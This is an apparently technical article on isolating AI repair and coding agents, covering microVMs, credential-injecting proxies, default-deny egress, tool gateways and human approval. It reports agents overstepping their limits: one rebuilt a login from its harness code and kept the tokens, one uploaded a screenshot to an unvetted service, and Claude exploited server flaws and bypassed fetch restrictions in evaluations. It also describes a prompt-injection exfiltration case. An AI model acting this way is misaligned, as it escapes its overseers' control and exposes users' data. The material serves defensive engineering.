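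A company can't always prepare the right packages in advance, because an agent decides what it needs as it works. In 30.8% of the 6,833 agent sessions that Sivaraman and colleagues analysed, the agent imported new packages after its first turn. Azure SRE Agent comes with more than 700 Python packages. According to Microsoft's documentation, it does not support installing arbitrary additional packages, but according to the company's engineering article, the agent can install packages in its microVM. Customers whose scripts need an unusual package should test whether the agent can install it. A fixed set of packages also improves security, because the agent can't install a malicious package that an attacker has published.

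### Whether the harness shares the sandbox

Azure SRE Agent originally kept its harness, tools and credentials on the same machine that ran the code its model wrote. Microsoft inherited this layout from coding assistants, which usually have a developer watching. During an early test, the agent's short-lived GitHub token expired while it was opening a pull request. The agent read the harness's source code, rebuilt the login procedure it found there, and asked a researcher to complete the login. It then saved the new tokens to its own disk. The agent was only trying to finish its task, but it had access to the harness that was supposed to control its credentials.

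Microsoft concluded that better checks inside the harness would not have solved the problem, because code that runs beside a check can read, change or stop it. It therefore moved the agent's reasoning and policy machinery into a trusted runtime and gave each agent a separate microVM for code and tools. Microsoft chose microVMs over containers so that each agent would have its own kernel. The runtime and the microVM communicate only through structured requests, and the runtime's files are not visible from the microVM. The agent can freely inspect files and start processes inside the microVM.

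Each tool call starts a new process with its own environment variables, which programs often use to receive credentials. Microsoft doesn't reuse processes, so one call can't read another's environment. This gives some of the benefit of a new sandbox per call without the start-up time. But a new process doesn't necessarily get a new disk, so any files that remain in the microVM after one call could still affect the next.

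Running the harness separately also has practical advantages. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* explains that an agent running inside its container cannot start reasoning until the container has started, and its run is lost if the container fails. Anthropic's hosted agent service keeps the harness and a session log outside the container, so the model can start reasoning before any container exists. A repair agent can therefore continue its investigation after a script crashes.

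### Anthropic's three designs

Anthropic uses a different boundary in each of three products. In claude.ai, its chat service, Claude runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, and files last only for the session. The code has no access to the user's computer. This setup protects Anthropic's infrastructure and also protects customers from one another, but it limits the agent to work that needs no lasting workspace.

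Claude Code, a coding agent, runs on the developer's own machine because it needs the developer's files and tools. Anthropic first relied on the developer to approve each write, shell command and network connection. It then added an operating-system sandbox, using Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. The sandbox lets the agent read files and write within its workspace, but blocks network access by default. Permission prompts fell by 84%.

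Claude Cowork does general office work on a user's desktop. Anthropic decided that the product's typical user could not be expected to judge shell commands, so it put the agent in a full virtual machine that can access only the chosen workspace and a settings folder on the host. The user can share a folder as read-only, writable, or writable without permission to delete. A hijacked agent can still damage files in a writable workspace, and connectors that the user adds give it access beyond that workspace.

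At first, Cowork's harness ran inside the virtual machine as well. This had a security advantage because no process outside the machine could grant exceptions. Claude Code has such a process, which decides whether to sandbox each command, and a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user can get it to run a command without protection. But with Cowork's harness inside the virtual machine, any failure while the machine was starting made Cowork unusable, so Anthropic moved the harness outside and kept code execution inside. Anthropic judged the effect on security minimal because the virtual machine still enforced the file and network limits.

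Microsoft and Anthropic chose similar layouts for different reasons. Microsoft wanted to put the harness beyond the agent's reach, while Anthropic wanted an agent that could keep responding when its sandbox failed. Cowork's history shows that an outside harness can be a weakness if it can switch the sandbox off. A harness for production work should be unable to do this, or should leave the decision to an administrator.

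Azure SRE Agent runs Model Context Protocol (MCP) tools inside its microVM. Anthropic moved Cowork's local MCP tools from the virtual machine to the host because they were hard to audit inside the virtual machine, broke when it was updated, and sometimes needed other programs on the host. Because these tools now run outside the virtual machine, they need their own limits, as with Codex.

Anthropic advises isolating an agent more strongly when its user is less able to supervise it. A repair agent that responds to an alert at 3:47 a.m. may have nobody watching its individual commands, even if an engineer later approves the restart. By that reasoning, it needs isolation closer to that of claude.ai or Cowork than to that of Claude Code. The stronger boundary also limits the security team, because monitoring software on the host cannot inspect activity inside Cowork's virtual machine.

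### Separating tools from one another

A sandbox around the whole agent does not stop one tool from influencing another through the model. *IsolateGPT* (2024) describes a research system that gives each third-party application its own execution space, with its own language model and memory. A central hub chooses which application to use and passes messages between applications, with the user's consent. In one test, a malicious ride-hailing application tried to add $10 to the fares a competitor reported. The attack succeeded in a comparison system without isolation but failed in IsolateGPT.

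The researchers ran IsolateGPT and the comparison system with GPT-4 on a 12-core AMD Ryzen 9 machine with 32 GB of memory. Isolation added no more than 30% to the response time for 75.73% of queries, and the overhead rose with the number of applications involved. Each exchange between applications requires more model calls, which add time separate from the time needed to start a container. IsolateGPT was as accurate as the comparison system on tasks that used applications.

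Of 1,598 attacks, 20.2% succeeded against the system without isolation. Under IsolateGPT, 7.6% led to a permission request with a warning and could succeed only if the user agreed, so the protection depends partly on the user reading the warning. The timings come from a 2024 model and a desktop assistant, so a company should not expect the same percentage from an operations agent today. The design is relevant to an agent that combines a trusted deployment tool with a log reader, because it keeps the log's text away from the model that operates the deployment tool unless something passes it on.

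### Kubernetes Agent Sandbox

Companies that already use Kubernetes can manage these environments through Agent Sandbox, an open-source project by one of Kubernetes' working groups. It adds an object type called Sandbox, which represents one long-running environment with a stable network name and, if needed, its own storage. Kubernetes' *Agent Sandbox* describes the project as an orchestrator that leaves isolation to software such as gVisor or Kata. It also works with standard containers, so creating a Sandbox does not guarantee a separate kernel, and a reviewer has to check which runtime its configuration selects.

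Podala Narasimha publishes a hardened configuration that runs an agent's generated code in gVisor, with one sandbox per session. Kubernetes normally gives each workload a service token for calling the cluster's API, but this configuration withholds the token so that a script cannot use it to change the cluster. The root filesystem is read-only, so the script cannot alter installed programs, and its temporary files go in a 512 MiB scratch directory. Limits of one processor core and 1 GiB of memory keep a runaway script from taking resources that other workloads need. The code runs without administrator rights, from an image whose exact contents the configuration fixes in advance.

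Creating a new sandbox for each session can delay the agent. Kubernetes (2026) estimates that starting a new pod, the unit in which Kubernetes runs containers, adds about a second. To reduce this delay, Agent Sandbox can keep a "warm pool" of pods that have already started. When an application submits a claim against a template, the controller assigns it a waiting sandbox within milliseconds. However, the company has to pay for machines to hold the idle sandboxes.

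The project can also pause a sandbox and later resume it with its files intact. Kubernetes presents this as a way for agents to keep installed packages and unfinished work between sessions. Podala Narasimha warns that a sandbox that persists across users can carry contamination from one session to the next. Pausing and resuming makes sense for a developer's private workspace. For a repair agent that several teams share, a fresh sandbox per session is safer, and the agent can save its findings where people can inspect them.

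### Managed support and patching

The Kubernetes services of the three largest cloud providers differ in how much of this they manage for the customer. Podala Narasimha compared them using the providers' documentation in late 2026.

| | Amazon EKS | Azure AKS | Google GKE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation runtime | No managed option; the company installs gVisor or Kata | Managed Kata, under the name Pod Sandboxing | Managed gVisor, under the name GKE Sandbox |
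| Agent Sandbox | Open-source version | Open-source version, with a documented Kata example | Managed add-on with warm pools |
| Condition or extra work | The company maintains the runtime on suitable machines | Machines must run Azure Linux | The company works within Google's gVisor-based design |

GKE takes the least work to set up. Google Cloud's *Agent Sandbox CRDs* lists settings for the sandbox's storage and for when it shuts down, and the add-on blocks sandboxes' network access by default. LogRocket's *Comparing AI agent sandbox platforms* says that a sandbox can last at most 14 days and that Google began charging for the service on 1 July 2026. AKS provides stronger isolation through a separate guest kernel, but the company has to run the Agent Sandbox controller itself.

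Despite the gap in EKS, Amazon does offer a managed sandbox. LogRocket also lists AWS Lambda MicroVMs, which use Firecracker outside EKS and are available in five regions. A company that runs its production services on EKS could run the agent's code in these MicroVMs, but it would then have to connect and monitor a second platform.

Whichever option a company chooses, it has to trust and patch the isolation software. Podala Narasimha lists flaws in the isolation runtime among the remaining risks in his design. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) confirmed a flaw in runc, since patched, that let a crafted container reach the host's files. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview saturated the paper's public benchmark of whether models can escape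 container sandboxes.

The code around the isolation software needs the same attention. Anthropic reports that gVisor, seccomp and the hypervisors held up across its products, while parts it had built itself failed, including a network proxy. Researchers also reported three vulnerabilities in Claude Code that let code from a project folder run before the user had agreed to trust the folder. Anthropic fixed them by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before reading the project's settings. Anthropic recommends established components over custom ones because the established ones have survived far more attacks.

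On EKS, the company itself has to patch gVisor or Kata. Managed services handle some of the patching, but a sandbox that started before an update may keep running the old software until someone replaces it. After a security patch, operators therefore need to replace warm-pool and long-lived sandboxes as well as update the template for new ones.

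## Keeping credentials and network access outside the sandbox

A cloud service accepts or refuses a request largely based on the credential sent with it, and the same credential usually works from an isolated microVM or an engineer's laptop. If a file in the sandbox contains a token that can delete production databases, any code that can read the file can delete the databases, however strong the isolation. Many tokens are also bearer credentials, which work for whoever presents them, so a copy that leaves the sandbox keeps working after the company destroys the sandbox.

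Tokens are often easy to find. Programs commonly read them from files or environment variables, which other code under the same account can usually read too. Coleman (2026) recounts in *Your agent will try to be helpful* that the agent at PocketOS used an API token from an unrelated file. *Caging the Agents* reports that an audit of its healthcare agents found credentials in shell start-up files, in workspace settings and in configuration files that every user of the machine could read.

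### Exchanging a handle for a credential

After its agent replaced an expired GitHub token by arranging a new login, Microsoft adopted the rule that the sandbox may use credentials but may not possess them. Ordinary tools such as git still ask for authentication in the usual way. They receive an opaque handle, a string that stands for a credential and is useless anywhere else. Suppose the repair agent wants to push a branch with a higher memory limit for prod-api:

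1. The agent calls git, which asks for a credential and receives a handle.
2. Git sends its request with the handle. The request has to pass through an egress proxy, a relay outside the microVM that handles all outbound traffic.
3. The proxy checks whether the handle is valid for this request.
4. If it is, the proxy inserts a short-lived credential into the request and sends it to GitHub.
5. GitHub accepts the push, and the handle stops working.

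The proxy applies four limits in the third step:

- **One call.** The handle works only during the tool call that requested it, not for the rest of the session.
- **One destination.** A handle for one repository does not work for another, even one belonging to the same organisation.
- **One operation.** A handle for pushing a branch gives no right to administer the repository.
- **One use.** Once the request is complete, sending the handle again produces nothing.

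A malicious script in the sandbox therefore gains very little by copying the handle. The proxy also renews credentials outside the microVM, so the agent no longer has a reason to look for another token when one expires. But nothing in this design checks whether a change is safe, so a hijacked agent can still push a harmful configuration to the permitted branch.

Microsoft's product documentation describes the exchange differently. In its step-by-step account, an "identity sidecar", a separate service that manages credentials, issues a short-lived token to the tool process, which then makes the authenticated call through the proxy. Later on the page, Microsoft writes that the proxy attaches the token and that tool code never handles tokens directly. The page also lists an option for private networks that supplies credentials through a mounted volume.

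This difference affects security because a malicious package in the tool process could read any real token held there and use it until it expires. According to the documentation, the managed identity tokens the agent uses for Azure last about an hour, and tokens for individual tool calls work only once. The "token" that reaches the process may be only the handle, which would reconcile the two accounts, but Microsoft doesn't say so. Customers should ask Microsoft which it is, and check what their own agent's tools can read.

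Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) show what such a check might involve in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*. They tested Corvic Security Vault, their own company's product, which also adds credentials outside the sandbox. From inside the sandbox, they searched 20 environment variables, 12 common credential locations and the headers of a request they had prepared, and found no credentials. An authenticated request to GitHub still succeeded. They also sent requests to services that echo back what they receive, and confirmed that the vault did not attach its credentials to requests for other sites.

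All 16 probes gave the expected security result, but this was a small test of one product by its makers, who did not try redirects or a compromised destination. One connection failed because the vault put the key in a header when the provider expected it elsewhere in the request. The failure exposed nothing, but the same fault would keep a repair agent from reaching its tools during an outage.

Kenney and colleagues also rated the risk from eight threats with and without the vault, on a scale that runs up to 25. With the vault, the rating for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, but the rating for a connection with excessive privileges fell only from 20 to 15. These ratings are judgments, not measurements, but the reasoning is sound because a token with write access to everything keeps that access wherever the company stores it.

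Other designs put the exchange in different places. In *Caging the Agents*, a helper container beside each agent holds the keys and limits the rate, size and destination of requests. An attacker who controls the agent can still send requests through the helper within those limits. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) uses a local broker that carries out specific actions for the agent, such as a web request that fits a fixed schema or a command on a remote server. This can give the agent narrower access than a handle does, but someone has to define the permitted actions in advance, whereas Microsoft's approach works with existing tools. Jin and colleagues describe a prototype and a plan for evaluating it.

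### Identity, scope and lifetime

The proxy or broker needs its own credential to hand out, and the simplest is a static API key, which a company creates once and stores. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that a service receiving the key cannot tell the intended agent from a compromised one, and that companies revoke these keys manually and irregularly.

Workload identity lets a program get credentials without a stored key. The platform that runs the program confirms the program's identity, and other services issue credentials on that basis. In Kubernetes, each program runs under a service account. Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's clouds can all link that account to a cloud role and issue a short-lived credential for the role.

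Podala Narasimha recommends a separate identity for each agent and each class of tool server. Tokens should be short-lived and bound to an audience (the service meant to accept them), so that a token for the log service would fail at the deployment service. He also recommends that the platform team control the link between the service account and the cloud role. Otherwise, an agent that can edit its own part of the cluster might be able to give itself more cloud permissions.

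In his design, the agent can't contact the cluster's API at all. Tool servers hold the credentials and make the calls.

A just-in-time credential is issued when a task needs it and expires soon afterwards. Anthropic does something similar for each Claude Cowork session. The user's credentials stay in the host's keychain, and the virtual machine receives a token with reduced permissions. An administrator can revoke that token without revoking the user's access.

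A short lifetime limits how long a thief can use a stolen token, but it does little to prevent damage from an agent's fast mistake. An hour is plenty of time for an agent that makes hundreds of calls in an incident to do damage, and the deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds. For destructive actions, the scope of the credential therefore matters more than its lifetime.

Some tokens also require the sender to prove that it holds a matching private key, so a copied token is useless by itself. This proof of possession doesn't show that the action serves the user's task, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* concludes that no type of credential is sufficient alone. Many companies have more basic problems. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, reports that agent software still handles secrets ad hoc.

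### Acting for a user

An agent with its own identity can become a confused deputy if it uses its full rights for anyone who asks. A delegated token addresses this by recording both the agent and the user it is acting for. The tool should then allow only actions that both the agent and the user are permitted to take.

For example, suppose the repair agent is allowed to restart services in staging and production, while a developer is allowed to restart services and delete storage volumes, but only in staging. When the developer uses the agent, it can only restart services in staging, because that is the only permission they share.

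Podala Narasimha implements this with OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange. The gateway between the agent and its tools exchanges the user's token for a narrower one that names both the user and the agent, and the tool server checks the permissions of both. For direct calls to Kubernetes, he suggests impersonation: the agent makes the request under the user's name, and the log records both identities. But the cluster then checks the request against the user's permissions, so another control has to enforce the agent's own limits.

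Microsoft's engineers state a similar rule, that the environment may narrow the caller's authority but the agent must never widen it. Azure SRE Agent's "on-behalf-of" feature works differently. Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent* explains that the agent first checks whether its own identity has the necessary permission, and uses that identity if so. Otherwise, it asks an administrator to authorise the action with the administrator's credentials, then returns to its own identity.

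With an administrator's consent, the agent can reach the union of the two sets, *A* ∪ *U*, where *U* is now what the administrator may do. This can still be sensible, for example when a company gives the agent only read access and has an administrator lend it write access for each repair. But a reviewer who sees "on behalf of" should not assume that the product limits the agent to the intersection of the two sets.

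Limiting an agent to the permissions it shares with the requesting user doesn't work when an alert starts the agent's work, because there is no requesting user. The agent's own permissions are then the only limit until a person joins. Anthropic considers it an open question whether an agent should have its own identity or inherit its user's, and suspects that the answer may be a blend. According to Podala Narasimha, there is also no standard way to pass a user's delegated identity along a chain of agents. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes combining hardware-held keys with limited mandates that a person signs, so that each action can be traced to the credential and the person who authorised it.

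### Default-deny egress

Data can leave a sandbox even when the sandbox contains no credentials. During Microsoft's development of Azure SRE Agent, someone asked the agent to interpret a screenshot. The agent had no tool for viewing images, so it found a free text-recognition service on the internet and uploaded the screenshot. This was a test image, but the same behaviour could have sent customer data to an unvetted company.

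Egress control restricts, from outside the sandbox, which network destinations the code inside may contact. A default-deny policy blocks every destination not on an allowlist. Podala Narasimha's policy lets the agent reach the cluster's name-lookup service, the tool gateway and one model provider. The sandbox for generated code normally gets no external access, so a malicious script could not send data out directly or download more code.

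The allowlist has to work by hostname because the IP addresses behind a hostname change. The three large managed Kubernetes services also differ in how they support hostname filtering. On Amazon EKS, the standard network plug-in cannot filter by hostname, so the company has to add Cilium, an open-source networking system, or force traffic through a proxy. Azure AKS offers hostname filtering as a paid add-on, and Microsoft warns that performance may suffer above roughly 1,000 requests per second per pod. Google GKE supports it on one version of its networking system, with a limit of 50 IP addresses per hostname.

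For Azure SRE Agent, the published descriptions again need comparing. Microsoft's engineering article describes egress as default-deny, and its security documentation says that a proxy limits traffic to known service domains. According to Microsoft's *Azure SRE Agent network integration (preview)*, however, the default mode lets the agent reach any address on the internet. Customers can choose among three modes:

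| Mode | Where the agent can connect | Microsoft's suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted (default) | Any internet address | Development, testing and non-sensitive work |
| Limited | Hostnames on an allowlist | Restricting destinations without routing traffic through the company's network |
| Azure VNet | Whatever the company's own network and firewall rules allow, with some exceptions | Production |

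An operator should therefore check the setting before giving the agent production access. The operator should also check the exceptions in the third mode. Traffic to the product's "connectors" still goes over the public internet during the preview, and administrators can switch on bypasses for code repositories, package registries and remote MCP tools. Microsoft describes the bypasses as transitional, and a company can prohibit them through Azure Policy.

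Network controls can also limit whose credentials an agent can use. When the agent reaches a private Kubernetes cluster through the company's network, its commands run under the agent's own identity, not an administrator's. Microsoft tells customers who want to lend the agent an administrator's rights for individual commands to keep the cluster's API publicly reachable and use one of the other two modes.

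### NVIDIA's mandatory controls

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* sets out three controls that the company's AI Red Team considers mandatory:

- Block network access except to known-good locations. This makes it harder for an attacker to take data out or to control the machine remotely.
- Block writes to files outside the agent's workspace. Some of those files run automatically when a user opens a terminal, so a change to one could run code outside the sandbox.
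- Block writes to the agent's configuration files, wherever they are. These files can define commands and local tools that start outside the sandbox, and NVIDIA would not let a user approve the agent's changes to them.

The two file controls support the network control, because code that starts outside the sandbox may escape the sandbox's network rules. NVIDIA recommends asking the user every time for other exceptions, since an attacker could exploit a remembered approval. Users should not be able to override the company's list of forbidden destinations and files.

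NVIDIA recommends, but does not require, keeping secrets away from the agent. It advises starting the sandbox with few or no credentials and injecting only what the current task needs, preferably through a broker that issues short-lived tokens. This choice is understandable because its guidance covers coding agents on developers' machines, where the most direct danger is that an attacker takes control of the machine or steals its files. For an agent with write access to production, credential control should be mandatory, because a harmful write normally goes to a destination that the allowlist has to permit.

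### Data leaving through an approved destination

The main objection to allowlists is that data can still leak through an approved destination. Anthropic learned this when an outside party disclosed a flaw in Claude Cowork. Its allowlist permitted traffic to Anthropic's own API, which Cowork needs to function. A malicious file in the user's workspace contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the workspace to that account. The proxy allowed the upload because it checked only the destination.

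Anthropic concluded that an allowlist entry is better understood as a "capability grant" because it opens every function available at that address. It fixed the flaw by adding a proxy that can read a request's contents as well as its destination. The proxy passes requests to Anthropic's API only if they carry the virtual machine's own session token, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key. It also blocks headers that could make the server fetch material from elsewhere.

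An inspecting proxy has to decrypt traffic between the sandbox and the service. It can then distinguish two accounts or repositories at the same hostname, which a hostname filter can't do. Microsoft's one-destination limit depends on the same ability. But the proxy handles sensitive traffic, so the company has to protect it too.

Anthropic put the new proxy inside the virtual machine, whereas Microsoft tries to put every control outside the agent's reach. Anthropic did so because a request's origin can be determined only inside the virtual machine. On Anthropic's servers, Cowork's requests look the same as any other customer's. However, code that gained full control of the virtual machine might be able to interfere with the proxy. A company could reduce this risk by adding a second proxy outside the machine to check requests again, as long as that proxy could recognise the session's token.

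Data can still leak through some channels even with inspection. The agent has to send its context to the model provider, including any sensitive data in it. Podala Narasimha lists this as a risk his design does not eliminate, and relies on contracts, data-residency rules and keeping sensitive material out of the context. Similarly, an agent that has to push code to GitHub could include confidential data in a change to a repository it is allowed to write to.

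Allowlists are still useful despite these gaps, but they need other controls alongside them. In an internal exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instruction came from the user, the model's defences had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concluded that only the environment could have stopped it, by blocking the outgoing request and keeping the credential file out of reach.

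In October 2026, Anthropic removed live internet access from its internal evaluations (Southern, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, 2026). Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) reported that the suspension covered all evaluations and would last until the company could guarantee control of its agents. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. Claude submitted a sensitive form, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. Anthropic said the cases it had identified had minimal real-world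 impact.

A repair agent needs network access to reach the services it repairs, but it seldom needs the open web. Podala Narasimha acknowledges that default-deny egress will break tools that fetch online documentation, though a company can supply copies of the manuals its agent uses most.

### Secrets that arrive as data

The handle and proxy protect the credentials the agent uses to log in to a service, but not secrets that the service returns as data. A permitted command may retrieve a database connection string, and a log or repository may contain a password in plain text. Kenney and colleagues cite the security company GitGuardian, which found about 23.8 million hardcoded secrets in public GitHub commits from 2024. Many may no longer work, but an agent that reads code and logs is likely to encounter some.

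Once such a secret enters the model's context, it can spread. During one investigation, Azure SRE Agent repeated a customer's credential in its report and stored it in memory, alongside a reminder not to use it. According to Microsoft's documentation, the agent discards raw query results when a conversation ends or when it condenses its context. But the product keeps conversation threads until someone deletes them, and memory files persist across sessions. A secret that the agent has quoted can therefore remain in threads and memory files after the query results are gone, and the people who change passwords may not think to check there.

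Microsoft is piloting a second boundary internally to prevent this. It removes sensitive values from tool output before the text reaches the model, since an instruction not to repeat a secret comes too late if the model has already read it. Microsoft claims protection only for secrets the system recognises and has published no detection rates. Kenney and colleagues note that matching known patterns can miss unfamiliar credential formats, and a password made of ordinary words may look like any other text.

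Scrubbing output before it reaches the model can also leave the original in the sandbox, where a script could read it. Podala Narasimha would have the tool that reads the log remove secrets before returning the result. In his design, no tool returns stored credentials either. This approach is safer where the company controls the tool. For outside tools and customers' repositories, the company still needs a filter in front of the model and should replace any working credential that gets past it.

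## Checking and approving each production write

A credential proxy can confirm that a request may go to a particular service, but it does not check the change the request would make. A gateway can check the write on its way out, the target system can check it on arrival, and the company can require a person's approval in between.

### The tool gateway and its rules

A tool gateway is a service between the agent and its tools that authenticates, checks and logs each call, and may refuse it. In Podala Narasimha's Kubernetes design, the gateway is the agent's only route to the cluster. The gateway identifies the agent and the user behind the request, then sends a description of the call to a policy engine, a program that applies written rules and returns a decision. Microsoft has published a proof-of-concept gateway of this kind for business-planning and customer-record systems. Microsoft's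 gateway can allow a call, deny it, require approval or mask data.

The rules have to cover a call's arguments as well as the tool's name. A tool that sets how many copies of a service run can be harmless or cause an outage, depending on the number. Podala Narasimha's sample policy lets the agent read within its assigned namespaces and open pull requests in approved repositories. It requires approval for restarts and scaling in production, and never lets the agent scale a service to zero. It also blocks any call that no rule permits.

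This default matters because lists of forbidden commands are easy to get around. Rashidi describes a test of 1,709 such lists from GitHub, in which a language model proposed bypasses and the researchers tested them in a sandbox. Depending on the kind of bypass, 69.0% to 98.6% of the lists were fragile. A request is harder to disguise in a tool with a few named arguments than in a shell, which accepts many spellings of the same command. Rashidi also describes the Open Agent Passport, which applies fixed rules before each tool call. Under a strict policy, it cut attackers' success rate from 74.6% to zero, assuming the attacker had not compromised the checking system.

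A gateway can check only the calls that reach it. Microsoft found that an action it had blocked in one of Azure SRE Agent's tools was still possible through another execution channel, and has since closed the gap. It also found that an MCP server could expand what it offered after a customer had connected it, and that the protocol could not detect this. Podala Narasimha's gateway records a hash (a short fingerprint) of each tool's description when the company approves it, and quarantines the server if the description changes. A server could still change its behaviour without changing the description. For tools the company runs itself, his design guards against this by locking the exact contents of the server's software.

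### A second check by the target system

Kubernetes' ordinary permissions control whether an agent can scale a service, but not how many copies it can request. An admission rule can forbid a particular number because the cluster's API server checks the content of each request against the rule.

Podala Narasimha shows how the two checks work together against the malicious log line described earlier, which contains an instruction to scale the checkout service to zero. If an agent reads the line and obeys, the gateway rejects the call because of its argument. If someone has misconfigured the gateway, or an attacker with a stolen token contacts the API server directly, the admission rule rejects the same change. The gateway has more information about the user and the session, but the API server is harder to bypass because it handles every change to the cluster.

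The sample admission rule needs adapting before it provides this protection, because it applies only to identities in a namespace called "agents". In Podala Narasimha's reference architecture, the changes come from tool servers with their own identities in another namespace, and he specifies that the rules should match those identities too. A team that copied the sample unchanged would be protected only by the gateway's refusal.

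Both rules also forbid only a copy count of zero. A request to cut the checkout service from twenty copies to one would pass the admission rule and could be nearly as harmful. In production, the gateway would hold the request for approval, so an engineer would have to notice the problem.

Keeping two sets of rules consistent takes work, and Podala Narasimha lists drift between policies among his design's remaining risks. Microsoft complains more broadly that companies scatter their agent rules across prompts, application code and policy engines. Its Agent Control Specification is an open format meant to put these rules in one portable file.

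### Checking browser agents at the web request

Some agents operate business applications through a web browser, using clicks and keystrokes as a person would. A gateway that receives only the clicks and keystrokes has little basis for approving or blocking them, because a click at the same position might open a record on one page and delete it on another. Blocking a single tool does not help much either. In *ceLLMate*, Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) stopped an agent from navigating directly to the website Hacker News, but the agent got there by searching for it and clicking on the result.

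The ceLLMate system checks the requests that the agent's browser sends to a website, because any click that changes data on the site has to produce one. For example, a particular request to GitLab always means "add an SSH key", however the agent found the button. The website's developers, or someone the company trusts, list these requests and the action each one performs in an "agent sitemap". Policies then allow, deny or set conditions on those actions.

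One sample policy lets an agent place an Amazon order only if the total is at most $50. The total appears on the page but not in the request, so ceLLMate reads it from the page and keeps the latest value until the browser places the order. An agent could still evade the limit by placing two $49 orders, so the policy can also count orders and allow only one. Limiting both the amount and the count would also suit an agent that issues refunds through a web form.

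To test ceLLMate, Meng and colleagues wrote 12 scripts that acted as a fully hijacked agent on GitLab. The scripts tried to delete projects, create access tokens and register an attacker's keys, while the active policy allowed only reading and writing issues. ceLLMate blocked all 12. It lengthened a sequence of page visits from 13.93 seconds to between 14.94 and 16.02 seconds, depending on the size of the sitemap.

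All 12 attacks needed an action that the policy forbade. ceLLMate would not stop a hijacked agent from posting confidential data in a comment it was allowed to write. It also does not inspect WebSockets, the continuous connections that many sites use for live updates. Actions missing from the sitemap are no better protected than before, so someone has to update the sitemap whenever the application changes.

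### Separating the reader from the planner

Rules on an agent's calls cannot stop injected text from influencing which permitted calls it makes. Podala Narasimha therefore splits the agent into a reader and a planner, which run separately under their own identities. The reader handles logs, tickets and other outside text, and has only read-only tools and no external network access. The planner chooses the actions but never receives the raw text. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners similarly recommend distinct "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator" roles.

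Podala Narasimha's second example, a restart in a payments service, shows the parts working together:

1. An alert reports a high error rate in the checkout service, and the planner receives the task.
2. The planner asks the reader to summarise recent logs and metrics. The gateway permits the queries, and the planner receives a structured summary as quoted data.
3. The planner proposes a restart. The gateway recognises a restart in production and suspends the call.
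4. An on-call engineer approves that exact call.
5. The gateway exchanges the credential and forwards the call to a tool server, which sends it to the cluster.
6. The API server checks permissions and admission rules before it accepts the restart.

A single trace records every step, so an investigator can later connect the restart to the alert and the approval.

How well the separation works depends on the summary. If the reader returns free text, it may paraphrase the attacker's instruction. A summary with fixed fields, such as an error rate and an error code, leaves less room for instructions, but an attacker who writes the logs can still falsify the values. CaMeL, the research design that Podala Narasimha adapts, enforces the separation with an interpreter that tracks what each piece of data may be used for. Running two agents in separate pods does not provide that tracking. Podala Narasimha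 also concedes that the reader's summary loses nuance, which could include the detail needed to identify the fault.

### Writing through a pull request

An agent can make many repairs without direct write access to production. For example, it can open a pull request to raise the memory limit of prod-api. Once an engineer merges the change, a deployment program such as Argo CD or Flux applies it. In Podala Narasimha's design, the agent's repository tool can only open pull requests, so a hijacked agent cannot merge its own pull requests.

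This focuses the reviewer on a complete change instead of a stream of commands. Some coding agents add an earlier checkpoint. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes how Devin has its user approve a plan first and the pull request later. People may review these larger units more carefully. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of its requests to run individual actions. This is weak evidence at best, because plans may simply need correcting more often.

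Pull requests are slower than direct writes, which matters during an outage. They are also less well suited to restarts than to configuration changes such as a new memory limit, because a restart leaves the intended configuration unchanged. A company that routes most repairs through pull requests will probably still need to allow a few direct actions that require approval.

### What an approver should see

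Podala Narasimha proposes showing the approver who made the request, the agent's reason, the exact arguments and a preview from a dry run. Many current prompts show much less. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agent misuse and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. Automatic approval was involved in 80 reports, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without its effect on the user's files. For instance, approving "python3 setup.py" authorises whatever code the script contains, even though the command looks routine.

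Checking an action's exact arguments is not always enough, because its harm may depend on earlier steps. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a user who asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Because of an injected instruction, the agent fills a file called report.csv with the individual invoice entries. When it later requests permission to send the auditor that file, nothing in the request looks wrong.

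One study tested four kinds of approval screen on 80 volunteers, each of whom judged six harmful and six harmless requests. The third screen added the user's original instructions and a full log in time order. The fourth contained the same facts as the third, but linked the relevant events and stated their combined consequence in one place.

| Approval screen | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
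|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Linked consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Linking that information gave a further adjusted gain of 7.9 percentage points, but this is uncertain, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point deterioration. When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, the last two screens did equally badly, and people approved 7 of 30 requests with each. Even with the best screen, people approved nearly a quarter of the harmful requests.

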